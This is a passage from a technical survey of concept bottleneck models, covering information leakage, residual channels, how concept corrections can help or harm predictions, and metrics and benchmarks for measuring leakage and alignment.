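| | Mutual information | 67 | 94 | 40 | 66 |

On CUB, the models trained with whitening and with the mutual-information penalty did equally well when given true concepts. With random concepts, the whitened model was still 60% accurate, so it must have been getting much of its information about the species from the residual code. Testing only with correct concepts would not have revealed this. The mutual-information penalty did not remove the overlap completely either, since the model trained with it was 19% accurate with random concepts, compared with 2% for a model without a residual channel.

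The penalty lowered ordinary accuracy by three points on CUB and five on OAI, where the model ended up slightly worse than a plain bottleneck. It also lowered accuracy when the concept labels were unreliable. When each photograph's own annotations replaced the majority vote, accuracy on CUB was 73% with the penalty and 76% without it, and supplying the annotated concepts did not close the gap.

The 2026 work covers CelebA, CIFAR-100, AwA2, CUB and OAI. Zabounidis and colleagues found significant overlap in standard concept-residual models. They report that the mutual-information penalty restored the models' reliance on concepts and their response to corrections without lowering accuracy, a better result than in 2023.

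Debot and Marra argue that removing overlap is neither sufficient nor necessary for representation interpretability, because a residual code with no concept information can still determine the label, and a predictor may not use a residual code that repeats the concepts. Removing overlap can also reduce accuracy for no benefit. In the XOR example, the two residual units depend entirely on the concepts, so a strong penalty would remove them and leave the linear predictor unable to do the task.

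Zero overlap does not guarantee that corrections help, either. In the example of the misread colours, if red and blue are equally common and the unit misreads both equally often, the mark shares no information with the colour but still turns a correction into an error. Training the label predictor on true concept values, as Zabounidis and colleagues did in 2023, avoids this problem because the predictor never learns to reverse them.

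### Updating the residual after a correction

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* allows some overlap between the concepts and the residual, and uses it. It gives the concept and residual logits one joint Gaussian distribution, so the rule that updates related concepts in a stochastic bottleneck also updates the residual units.

With CUB cut to 22 concepts, the model was 68.2% accurate before any corrections, compared with 49.0% for a stochastic bottleneck without residual units. Correcting all 22 concepts raised the model's accuracy above 90%. A linear classifier given the true concepts reached only 84.9%, so the residual units were still contributing.

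These results also depended on an extra loss for errors that remain after every concept has been corrected. Without this loss, a model with 20 residual units still responded to corrections, but one with 500 hardly did. Concept accuracy was similar in both, so the larger model was making little use of the concepts it predicted. The joint distribution alone did not prevent this. An update also has little effect if the network assigns a covariance near zero for that image, even when the concept and the residual unit vary together across the dataset.

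### Limiting which concepts can affect which labels

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes CREAM, a model in which a user specifies which concepts may influence one another and which may influence each label. The network sets all other connections to zero. In a dataset of clothing pictures, for example, the concept "tops" can affect "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt" but not "sandal". The residual channel has one number per class, connected only to that class. During training, the model switches off the whole channel with probability $p$, so the label predictor has to learn to work without it.

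The clothing dataset has ten equally common classes, but its eight concepts separate them into six groups. A predictor that uses only the true concepts can therefore be right at most 60% of the time.

| Model | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 92.7% | – |
| Plain bottleneck | 91.2% | 96.7% |
| CREAM without channel | 57.1% | 99.1% |
| CREAM | 92.4% | 99.1% |

The plain bottleneck exceeded the 60% limit by 31 points, so its concept codes must have leaked. CREAM without the channel stayed below the limit, and adding the channel recovered nearly all the accuracy of the unrestricted network. The residual numbers varied as they should, most for classes that the concepts do not distinguish, such as "T-shirt" and "shirt", and hardly at all for "trouser" and "dress", which the concepts identify.

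When Kalampalikis and colleagues removed parts of CREAM, the limits on which concepts could affect which labels were enough to keep accuracy below 60%. They describe CREAM as free of leakage in such cases, but their measure counts only accuracy above what the true concepts allow. A model at 57% gets a leakage score of zero even if its codes contain extra information that it uses badly or not at all. Setting the limits also requires knowing in advance which concepts matter for which labels. On CUB, where every concept can affect the label, CREAM's concept accuracy was 86.8%, compared with 94.2% for a hard autoregressive bottleneck.

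To check that the channel does not dominate, Kalampalikis and colleagues calculate the concepts' share of the model's predictive power, which they call Concept Channel Importance and recommend keeping at 0.5 or above. Suppose the concepts alone improve a prediction score by 0.6, the channel alone by 0.7, and both together by 0.9. The concepts add 0.6 if they come first and 0.2 if they come second, an average of 0.4. The same calculation gives the channel 0.5. The concepts' share is then $0.4/0.9=0.44$, just below the recommended minimum.

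Switching the channel off more often in training raised this share and made corrections more effective. On CUB, removing up to 55% of the concepts hardly changed CREAM's accuracy. With $p=0.1$, the concepts' share fell below one half once about 40% of them were removed, but with $p=0.8$ it stayed above one half even when only about 10% remained.

Debot and Marra tried the same kind of dropout on CelebA with a different model. It could raise the SIS only so far before reducing accuracy, and their own penalty achieved larger gains. Dropout trains the predictor to work when the channel is off, but does not discourage it from relying on the channel when it is on.

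## Whether leakage must be removed: the test of interventions

Many of the methods described so far try to reduce information beyond the named concepts, on the view that it is a defect. Espinosa Zarlenga argued in 2026 that this is often a mistake, because a model with too few concepts needs the extra information to be accurate. Both the argument and the replies to it depend largely on what happens when a person corrects a model's concepts.

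### Three claims against leakage

The most common complaint is that leakage spoils interventions. A correction that overwrites a code also erases whatever else the code held. If a model tells cats from dogs by comparing its probabilities for "fur" and "tail", setting "fur" to 1 destroys the comparison. Havasi and colleagues point out that a correction can therefore make the prediction worse even when it is true of the animal. In support of this complaint, Galliamov and colleagues reported that their penalised models improved steadily with corrections.

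A second complaint is that leakage makes it misleading to explain a prediction by its concepts, as Mahinpei and colleagues concluded. A supervisor who sees a high value for "fur" cannot tell whether the model detected fur or is using the unit to encode something else.

The safety argument for removing leakage is that leaked information may be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added noise to bird photographs and then corrected every concept. A standard bottleneck was then equally accurate on clean and noisy photographs, because the corrections had replaced its whole code with constants. A concept embedding model remained much less accurate on the noisy ones because its corrected vectors still depended on the image, an effect they call leakage poisoning.

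Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that safety concerns are legitimate but sets them aside, arguing that any neural network can learn unreliable shortcuts. This argument is more convincing for shortcuts in general than for leakage poisoning, which the standard bottleneck avoided once its concepts were corrected.

### The argument for keeping the information

Espinosa Zarlenga's case has three steps:

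1. Concept sets are usually incomplete outside benchmarks.
2. Users will not accept a large loss of accuracy in return for interpretability.
3. An accurate model must therefore give its label predictor information that the true concepts do not contain, namely $I(Y;X\,|\,C)$.

The earlier discussion of incomplete concept sets covered the reasons for the first step. Espinosa Zarlenga cites two user studies for the second, but whether it holds probably depends on the application. Havasi and colleagues recommend using a residual channel when accuracy matters most and a partial explanation is enough, and averaging it out when the operator has to know every concept behind a prediction.

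The third step follows from the definition of an incomplete set, but it shows only that the information has to reach the label predictor, not that the concept codes have to store it. Espinosa Zarlenga counts a residual channel as a form of leakage, whereas Havasi and colleagues introduced theirs as a remedy for leakage. Almudévar and colleagues use a minimal bottleneck to strip extra information from the concept codes, but they also suggest adding a separate variable to hold what the task needs. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as leakage. Both camps accept that a model may use extra information kept separate from the concepts, but they disagree about whether that information may share a code with them.

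### Sufficiency and localisation

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose each concept's code $\hat C_i$ consists of a part $\bar C_i$ that a correction changes and a residual part $R_i$ that it leaves alone. Let $R$ stand for all the residual parts together, and let the subscript $-i$ mean "all concepts except $i$". The conditions are

$$\text{sufficiency:}\quad I(Y;R\,|\,C)\approx I(Y;X\,|\,C),$$

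$$\text{localisation:}\quad I(Y;\bar C_i\,|\,R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\,|\,C_{-i}).$$

Sufficiency means that the residual parts contain all the information about the label that the true concepts lack. Localisation means that a concept's information about the label is found only in the part that a correction changes.

For example, suppose the label in the toy world states both the shape's colour and which half of the image it is in, but only colour is annotated. Colour leaves one bit of the label unknown. If the residual code stores only which half the shape is in, it supplies that bit, so sufficiency holds. The colour code then contributes one bit of its own, as the true colour does, so localisation holds too. If the residual code stores the whole label, sufficiency still holds, but localisation fails because the colour code contributes zero bits instead of one.

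The printed definition of localisation can be too strict when concepts and missing information interact. In the earlier task of finding red squares in the left half, with shape and colour annotated, the ideal residual code again stores only the half. Colour supplies 0.25 bits about the label when the shape and the half are known, but 0.16 bits when only the shape is known. The two sides of the definition differ even though nothing is stored in the wrong place, because only the left-hand side conditions on the residual.

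Both conditions describe the codes, not the label predictor. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that a hybrid model, which has a separate residual channel, can meet both conditions and still ignore corrections. On this account, benign leakage is necessary for a model to be accurate and responsive to corrections, but does not guarantee either.

### Training with every concept corrected

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective, the task loss after every concept has been corrected:

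$$\mathcal L_{\text{int}}=\mathbb E\big[-\log p_f\big(y\,|\,g(x\,|\,C:=c)\big)\big].$$

Here $g(x\,|\,C:=c)$ is the set of codes after true values have replaced all the predicted concepts. The codes keep whatever the corrections do not overwrite. Computing the loss takes one more pass through the label predictor, which made training a concept embedding model take about 10% longer.

A short proof connects this loss to sufficiency. For given codes, the lowest loss that any label predictor can reach is the uncertainty that remains about the label:

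$$H(Y\,|\,C,R)=H(Y\,|\,C)-I(Y;R\,|\,C).$$

The term $H(Y|C)$ depends only on the data, so the model can lower the loss only by storing more of the missing information in $R$. The proof assumes that corrections change only the concept parts and that the label predictor can represent the true probabilities. In the experiments, the label predictor was a single linear layer, which cannot always represent them, as the exclusive-or example showed.

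The loss does not enforce localisation. In the task with colour and half, a residual code that stores the whole label reduces the loss to zero. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that training favours localisation anyway, because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions first, and reading the colour from the unit that already contains it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

To test the hypothesis, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with no concept loss, replacing the values of 22 units near the output with the true values of 22 concepts whenever the new loss was computed during training. Those units came to predict their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, and correcting them raised accuracy. This is good evidence that the loss moves concept information into the units being corrected, but not that the other units stopped encoding it.

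Several older methods resemble this loss. Independent training, which fits the label predictor to true concept values, is the limiting case as the weight on $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ grows. RandInt, which corrects random concepts during training, approximates the loss.

### The bird test

The main experiment used CUB with only 7 of its 28 groups of attributes, which left 22 concepts. Before adding the new loss, Espinosa Zarlenga compared how several leaky designs responded to corrections. Concept embedding models trained with RandInt and hybrid models with few free units became more accurate, so leakage does not always make interventions ineffective. But hybrid models with 500 free units, jointly trained bottlenecks that use logits, and concept embedding models without RandInt hardly improved or became worse.

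With all 112 concepts, each of these designs improved when corrected, though the concept embedding model without RandInt improved only a little. The failures therefore came from leakage combined with an incomplete concept set. Adding $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ with a large weight made the failing models respond to corrections on the 22-concept task too.

The closest comparison was between a hybrid model with 500 free units, trained with the new loss, and an independently trained bottleneck with almost no leakage. Both had linear label predictors, so Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species.

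| Model | Species accuracy | Concept AUC | Top five weights shared with the independent bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 47.6% | 93.90% | 4.45 (another random seed) |
| Hybrid with $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ | 73.3% | 93.65% | 4.31 |
| Hybrid without $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ | – | – | 2.01 |

The hybrid model was 26 percentage points more accurate than the independent bottleneck, predicted the concepts about equally well, and gave its largest weights to nearly the same concepts. With several concepts corrected, it was also more accurate than the independent bottleneck with all 22 corrected, so it was still using information from outside the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why anyone should call one of these models interpretable and not the other.

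The accuracy and the response to corrections are strong evidence against the claim that leakage necessarily ruins interventions. The other two measures are weaker evidence of interpretability. Concept AUC shows whether a unit contains its concept, not whether the model uses other information. The weight comparison shows that the hybrid model ranks the concepts much as the bottleneck does, since two random sets of five from the 22 concepts would share only 1.1 on average. But it leaves out the combined effect of the 500 free units, which can outweigh five large concept weights even if each unit's own weight is small. Most of the 26-point gain must have come from those units, and nobody knows what they represent.

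Giving the model the concepts of a random image, as Zabounidis and colleagues did, would show more directly how much it relies on the free units.

Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that partial explanations are useful, which is reasonable, since experts often give them too. The further argument, that with an incomplete concept set even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions, seems mistaken. If a label predictor receives only the concepts, they fully account for its prediction, even when that prediction is wrong, though they cannot account for the true label. A user who chooses the model with leakage therefore gets a better prediction but only a partial explanation of it.

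Tests on other datasets gave similar results but also showed the method's limits. On AwA2 with nine concepts, the new loss made a jointly trained bottleneck with one number per concept more accurate than an independent one. This advantage shrank as concepts were corrected, because each correction overwrote some of the leaked information. On SUN, which has about 20 images for each of 717 kinds of scene, Espinosa Zarlenga switched off 75% of the residual units at random during training to keep the units from memorising the images.

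For leakage to help after a correction, then, it has to survive the correction. That is also what causes leakage poisoning. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried to resolve this conflict with MixCEM, which gives each concept a fixed vector $\bar{\mathbf c}_i$ and adds an image-dependent residual $\mathbf r_i(x)$ only to the extent that the model is sure of the concept:

$$\mathbf c_i=\bar{\mathbf c}_i+\big(1-H(\hat p_i)\big)\,\mathbf r_i(x).$$

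There is one such vector for "present" and another for "absent". The residual keeps 71% of its strength when the predicted probability is 0.95 (an entropy of 0.29 bits), but only 3% when the probability is 0.6. Concept predictions were much less certain on noisy photographs, so the residual tends to fade when it is least reliable. MixCEM responded better to corrections than the competing models on both familiar and unfamiliar images. However, the safeguard depends on the model being uncertain, so it would not help if the model were confidently wrong about an unfamiliar image.

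### A true correction that makes the prediction worse

The earlier example of the misread colours shows that leakage can meet both conditions for being benign and still do harm. The label is the colour, and the residual code is 1 for the 10% of images whose colour the encoder misreads. When the code is 1, the label predictor reverses the encoder's reading. Red is coded as 1 and blue as 0, and both colours are equally common and equally often misread.

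| Share of images | True concept and label | Predicted concept | Residual | Prediction | Prediction after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A correction changes only the last two rows. The residual stays at 1 in those rows, so the predictor reverses the corrected value, and the error rises from 0% to 10%.

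Sufficiency holds exactly because the true concept determines the label, so the residual adds nothing. Localisation also holds exactly because, given the residual, the predicted concept supplies one bit about the label, as the true concept does. The concept set is also complete. The harm comes from the label predictor, which has been fitted to a particular kind of mistake in the predicted concept.

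Training with $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ would change this model. When the residual is 1, reversing the concept lowers the ordinary task loss, while keeping it lowers the new loss. If the new loss has a weight above 1, the model learns to keep the concept, so the error after correction falls to 0 but the error before correction rises to 10%. The encoder could avoid the conflict by storing the label in the residual. The model's predictions would then always be right, but correcting the concept would not change them.

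In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved a more general result that holds for any misreading rate $p$ below one half. In their theorem, a concept $C$ and an unannotated factor $U$ are both fair bits, and the label is $Y=C+bU$ with $b>1$. The residual code records whether the *predicted* concept differs from $U$. The label predictor can therefore recover $U$ exactly from the predicted concept and the residual code, even when the concept is misread.

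With $p=0.01$ and $b=10$, the prediction is off by 1 in the 1% of images with a misread concept, so the average squared error is 0.01. Correcting the concept fixes that error but invalidates the comparison, so the predictor gets $U$ wrong in the same images and is off by 10. This raises the average squared error to 1, even though localisation holds exactly and the residual is only 0.08 bits short of sufficiency. Reducing $p$ brings the codes arbitrarily close to sufficiency, and increasing $b$ makes the harm arbitrarily large.

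The theorem can say "arbitrarily" only because the label can be enlarged freely. The predictor in this construction is wrong in 1% of cases both before and after the correction. The added squared error is always less than $4p$ times the variance of the label, so if the label's scale is fixed, the added error approaches zero as the codes approach sufficiency. The example with the misread colours does not have this weakness, since its error rate rises by 10 percentage points while both conditions hold exactly.

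Neither result contradicts the claim that benign leakage is necessary but not enough. But the results show that it is misleading to describe the codes alone as "benign", because the same codes can be safe or harmful depending on how the label predictor uses them.

### Correcting some concepts but not others

In practice, a radiologist or birdwatcher will correct a few concepts and leave the rest. Verghese and colleagues therefore define harm for any set $S$ of corrected concepts. If $\mathcal R_S$ is the average task loss after correcting them, with the residual code held fixed, the harm is

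$$\eta(S)=\mathcal R_S-\mathcal R_\varnothing,$$

where $\mathcal R_\varnothing$ is the loss with no corrections. Endpoint harm is the value once every concept has been corrected, and partial harm is the value for a smaller set.

Endpoint harm and partial harm can differ. Suppose the loss starts at 0.50, rises to 0.65 when a user corrects the bill, and falls to 0.40 when the user also corrects the wing. The endpoint harm is −0.10, an improvement, but a user who stops after the bill has increased the loss by 0.15. Partial harm can occur even with a complete concept set, because correcting one of two related concepts may produce a combination absent from the label predictor's training data. The full-intervention loss does not prevent this because it measures only the endpoint.

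Verghese and colleagues add a monotonicity loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{mono}}=\mathbb E\big[\max\big(0,\ \ell_{S\cup\{i\}}-\ell_S\big)\big].$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the task loss on an example after correcting the concepts in $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. In the example above, the first step adds 0.15 and the second adds nothing. There are too many possible steps to check all of them, so each training batch uses five, sampled from random points in random orders.

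The penalty can change the residual code and the label predictor but not the concept predictions. In simulations, allowing it to change the concept predictions made them noticeably less accurate. The penalty must be combined with the ordinary task loss, because a model could otherwise lower the penalty by making its label predictions worse before a correction.

The simulations covered 10,500 hybrid models with five annotated concepts, few enough to test every order of correction. Without either extra loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. The full-intervention loss made correcting all five concepts beneficial on average, but correcting only some of them could still do harm. Adding the monotonicity loss cut the largest such harm by up to 99.7%. The monotonicity loss alone was less effective against harm after all five corrections, so the two losses complement each other. This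 harm was greater when the label depended more on unannotated concepts.

For a test on photographs, Verghese and colleagues drew 80 sets of 50 concepts from CUB's 312 attributes and used each photograph's own annotations. They trained three hybrid models on each set, all with 32 residual units and a frozen CLIP encoder, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders.

Ordinary training gave an average endpoint harm of 0.0198 nats. The full-intervention loss reduced this to −0.0019, a slight benefit. However, 91.2% of the orders still included a harmful state, and the largest partial harm averaged 0.0054. Adding the monotonicity loss reduced these two figures to 51.4% and 0.0004. Species accuracy was almost the same for all three, at 77.9%, 78.2% and 78.1%. The squared error of the concept predictions rose from 0.141 under ordinary training to 0.156 with the full-intervention loss and 0.146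 with both losses.

Harm fell consistently across the concept sets, but the amounts are small. A rise of 0.0198 nats lowers the probability given to the right species by about 2% on average, and one of 0.0054 lowers it by about half a percent. The share of harmful orders is less alarming than it sounds, because an order counts as harmful if the loss ever exceeds its starting value by more than a hundred-millionth of a nat.

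The benefit of correcting concepts was even smaller. With the full-intervention loss, supplying all 50 annotated values raised the probability of the right species by only about 0.2%. The residual units may already have provided most of the information the models needed, or the annotations of single photographs may have been too unreliable to help. Preventing harm does not by itself make corrections useful. If a model's predictions did not depend on its concepts at all, corrections would do no harm in any order and the monotonicity penalty would be zero.

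## How alignment and leakage are measured

Interventions test how predictions respond to corrections, but they only indirectly indicate what a code contains. Other measures test whether a code contains information beyond its concept, whether the codes relate to each other as the concepts do, and whether the concept predictions are correct on the images people will use the model on. Task accuracy and concept accuracy don't reliably measure any of these properties.

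### What accuracy leaves open

A bottleneck can be accurate even if its concepts mean nothing. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) fitted concept layers to pretrained image networks. Their concepts included random strings, such as "yeoxs", and words from Wikipedia's article on Roman law. A vision-language model scored how well each image matched each term, and the concept layer learned to predict those scores. The bottlenecks still classified photographs of 100 kinds of object with over 85% accuracy.

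These models had a linear concept layer followed by a linear label predictor. Suppose the pretrained network outputs two numbers, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and the "concepts" are their sum and difference. For any weights $a$ and $b$,

$$af_1+bf_2=\tfrac{a+b}{2}(f_1+f_2)+\tfrac{a-b}{2}(f_1-f_2),$$

so the label predictor can compute anything that a linear classifier could compute from the original numbers. Tapli and colleagues call such a concept layer mathematically redundant. That is true if there are at least as many independent concepts as numbers in the network's output, but a smaller set does discard information.

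After a nonlinear step was added to the concept encoder, using random strings instead of relevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points, from about 85% to roughly 60%. Guessing gives 1%. The nonlinear step made the choice of concepts matter, but meaningless ones still carried much of the information needed for the task.

Tapli and colleagues also propose a check on the concept set before training. For each image, they convert the scores of the 100 best-matching concepts into shares that add up to 1 and compute the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out and is at most 4.61 nats. On the object photographs, the entropy was 3.66 with relevant concepts and 4.50 with Roman law terms. On CUB, it was 4.31 with bird attributes and 4.49 with the legal terms, so the check only narrowly separated the two sets. The check assesses the concept set, and a relevant set can still produce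 codes that leak.

High concept accuracy does not rule out leakage. On MPI3D and Shapes3D, most of the bottlenecks that Almudévar and colleagues tested leaked despite perfect concept accuracy.

### Impurity scores

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced two scores in 2023 for how much a code reveals about other concepts. For the oracle impurity score, a small probe network learns to predict concept $j$ from code $i$ alone, and its AUC becomes the entry $A_{ij}$ of a table. A second table, $A^*$, comes from repeating this with the true concepts in place of the codes. With $k$ concepts, the score is

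$$\text{OIS}=\frac{2}{k}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\big(A_{ij}-A^*_{ij}\big)^2}.$$

The score runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the toy world's concepts are colour and "in the right half", and the colour logit also stores position in its magnitude. The probe can then predict both concepts perfectly from the colour code, although the true colour doesn't help predict position. One entry, for predicting position from colour, is therefore 1 instead of 0.5, so the score is $\tfrac22\times0.5=0.5$.

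The second table accounts for natural correlation between concepts, which the DCI disentanglement score does not. However, the score squares the differences, so it also rises when a code predicts its own concept badly. A user can tell inaccuracy from leakage only by looking at the individual entries.

The niche impurity score examines groups of codes. A concept's niche contains every code whose correlation with the concept, ignoring the sign, exceeds a threshold $\beta$. A probe then tries to predict the concept from all the codes outside the niche. The score averages the probes' AUCs over concepts and thresholds:

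$$\text{NIS}=\int_0^1\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\text{AUC}_j(\beta)\,d\beta.$$

A value of 0.5 means that the codes outside each niche are useless for predicting the concept. In the same example, the colour logit has no linear correlation with position, so it lies outside position's niche even though it predicts position perfectly. The position code doesn't help predict colour. The AUC is therefore 1 for position and 0.5 for colour, and the score is about 0.75. Because the probe receives several codes at once, it can detect a concept that can be predicted only from a combination of them. But the score doesn't include a comparison with the true concepts, so natural correlation between concepts can raise it.

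### Leakage scores

Neither impurity score considers the label. Parisini and colleagues turned the definitions of task leakage and inter-concept leakage into scores in 2025. Leaving normalisation aside, concept-task leakage (CTL) is the average over concepts of

$$I(\hat C_i;Y)-I(C_i;Y),$$

and inter-concept leakage (ICL), as Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, describe it, is the average over pairs of

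$$I(\hat C_i;\hat C_j)-I(C_i;C_j).$$

Both measures are zero when the codes contain only the true concept values. If the shape code and the colour code each also store which half the object is in, they share one bit that the true concepts do not, so ICL is one bit. If only the colour code stores the half, the two codes share nothing and ICL is zero, even though the colour code leaks.

CTL examines one code at a time, so it can miss leakage like that in the "fur" and "tail" example. The conditional measure of Makonnen and colleagues, $I(Y;\hat C\,|\,C)$, avoids this problem. To estimate it, they train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the codes. The estimate is the difference between the two classifiers' average log losses.

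In the worked example with one leaked bit, subtracting 0.8 times the true concept from the code leaves either 0.01 or 0.19. A linear classifier given the code and the true concept can therefore recover the label and detect the whole bit. But it would detect almost none of the information about position in the colour logit, because the opposite trends for red and blue cancel out. A more flexible classifier could detect this information but may overfit a small dataset. In simulations, Makonnen and colleagues found that the choice of classifier affected how stable the estimates were, and that boosted decision trees were the most reliable.

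The score Almudévar and colleagues used for the minimal bottleneck works the same way but replaces the label with a withheld factor, so it also detects information that is useless for the task. It can only be used if someone has recorded the factor, which is easy with computer-drawn images and usually impossible with photographs.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two descriptions of the same images by checking whether images that are similar under one are also similar under the other. Let each row of $Z$ hold the codes for an image and each row of $C$ its concept values, with the average of every column subtracted. In its linear version,

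$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\|C^\top Z\|_F^2}{\|C^\top C\|_F\,\|Z^\top Z\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1.

If shape and colour are each coded as −1 or 1, a code that copies both has a CKA of 1. Adding a third number that stores the half lowers the CKA to $2/\sqrt6\approx0.82$. Rotating the first code by 45 degrees leaves its CKA at 1, even though each number now mixes shape and colour. CKA therefore cannot show that each concept has its own dimension. It also responds weakly to information stored in small variations. For a one-number code and a single concept, CKA equals their squared correlation, which is 0.97 for the colour logit with magnitudes from 10 to 17, even though that logit leaks three bits.

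| Measure | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle impurity | True concepts, a probe for each code and concept | Unannotated factors, information split between codes |
| Niche impurity | True concepts, probes for groups of codes | Unannotated factors |
| Concept-task and inter-concept leakage | True concepts, an estimate of mutual information; labels for the first | Information split between several codes |
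| Conditional leakage | True concepts, labels, two trained classifiers | Information irrelevant to the label |
| Withheld-factor score | True concepts, recorded hidden factors, two trained classifiers | Factors that nobody recorded |
| Kernel alignment | True concepts | Mixing of concepts, small variations |

### Which scores track leaked information

Almudévar and colleagues tested whether measures computed from only concepts and codes could stand in for the withheld-factor score. On each of five datasets, they ranked their models by each measure and by leakage, then compared the rankings. The table gives the absolute value of the rank correlation. Less leakage should go with a lower oracle impurity score and with higher values of the other two measures.

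| Measure | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel alignment | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Oracle impurity | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.99 |

Kernel alignment and oracle impurity tracked leakage more consistently than disentanglement did. Almudévar and colleagues suggest using these two measures to choose the strength of the minimal bottleneck's penalty when the hidden factors are unknown. Disentanglement tracked leakage best on AwA2, but leakage there ranged only from 0.7% to 1.6%, so the ranking depends on very small differences.

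Each correlation covers at most nine models, three of which are minimal bottlenecks with different penalty strengths. Their penalty pulls every code towards a fixed point for its concept value, which both reduces leakage and raises kernel alignment. The correlations may therefore be weaker among designs without such a penalty.

### A benchmark with a known rule

Natural datasets make it hard to tell whether an error comes from the model or the annotations. Skirzyński and colleagues found that 72 of 123 papers they reviewed, all published since 2020, used CUB, whose labels are noisy and partly missing. They built a benchmark of 7,680 cartoon robots of two fictional types, "Glorps" and "Drents". Researchers can set the rule that determines a robot's type, how common each robot is, how visible its parts are, which concepts have labels, how many labels are wrong or missing, and who makes the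 corrections.

In the main experiment, a round head, round body, closed mouth, antennae and triangular ears each add 6 points to a robot's score. Pointy feet add 8, knees subtract 3, elbows subtract 2, and the score also includes a constant of −16.5. The probability that a robot is a Glorp is $\sigma(4.2\times\text{score})$. A robot with pointy feet, knees and two of the first five features scores 0.5, which gives it an 89% probability of being a Glorp. Without the knees, it scores 3.5 and is almost certainly a Glorp.

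Two concept sets differed in how they described the feet. The first had one concept for whether feet were pointy or flat. The second had a separate concept for each of the six foot types in the training images, as an annotator who had seen only those images might list them. The test images contained ten types. An ordinary network was 88% accurate. With the first set, a plain bottleneck's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.0% after every concept was corrected. With the second, it rose from 77.6% to only 85.7%, because no correction could indicate whether an unfamiliar foot was pointy.

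Concept embedding models could in principle recover the missing foot shape from the image. To see whether they did, Skirzyński and colleagues trained probes on the codes of robots with unfamiliar feet. The probes identified pointy feet with at least 99% accuracy, but this information had little effect on the label predictions. In three of four training runs, pointy feet changed the predictor's logit by 7.6 to 13.3 on familiar foot types and by only 0.1 to 1.6 on unfamiliar ones.

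The leakage scores were misleading in a different way. The table gives both scores for models trained on the second concept set. The probabilistic bottleneck represents each concept as a Gaussian distribution. The energy-based bottleneck learns how well images, concepts and labels fit together.

| Model | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
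| Concept embedding | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

Until someone corrects a concept, the energy-based model predicts the label from its encoding of the image and bypasses the concept predictions. The concept predictions therefore don't have to contain extra information, and the model appears almost free of leakage. The Sidechannel Independence Score is designed to detect this kind of bypass, whereas CTL and ICL measure leakage only in the concept predictions.

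These scores come from a single training run, but the withheld-factor test of Almudévar and colleagues supports the explanation. On Shapes3D, an energy-based model's representation scored 47.1% for withheld factors that the task needed, slightly more than the 45.5% of a network trained without concepts. Correcting concepts also revealed the bypass. With the first set of robot concepts, correcting at most one concept lowered the energy-based model's accuracy from 87.3% to 85.0%, because the model then switched from using the image to using its concept predictions. Correcting all the concepts raised accuracy to 91.0%.

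A second benchmark illustrates how average concept accuracy can be high even when serious errors are common. The task is to decide whether a completed Sudoku board is valid, and the 27 concepts are the validity of each row, column and block. The board is valid only if all 27 are. When Skirzyński and colleagues lowered the image resolution, concept accuracy fell from 97.5% to 92.3%, and the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from 25% to 59%. When required to be 99% accurate on the boards it classified, a plain bottleneck model could classify 80% of boards without help at the higher resolution and 59% at the lower one. An ordinary network could classify less than 5% at either resolution.

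### Shuffled concepts and a model's own answers

Park's shuffled-label test, described earlier, trains a model on concept labels that belong to other images. On CIFAR-100, where random guessing gives 1% accuracy, the label-free bottleneck still reached 65.3%. That model has linear layers on top of a pretrained network, so the result fits Tapli and colleagues' explanation.

The shuffled test retrains the model, so it assesses a design rather than the codes of a particular finished model. It may also miss some leakage, because an encoder trained only on shuffled labels learns to give every image nearly the same probabilities, which carry little information. An encoder trained on real labels would give probabilities that vary with the image and could leak information about it.

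Park's second test compares a finished model's accuracy when the label predictor uses the model's own concept predictions with its accuracy when the predictor receives all the true concepts. On CIFAR-100, the true concepts raised the hard bottleneck's accuracy from 62.0% to 75.1% but greatly lowered the label-free one's. A drop suggests that the predictor relied on something other than the concept values, though wrong concept labels could also cause it.

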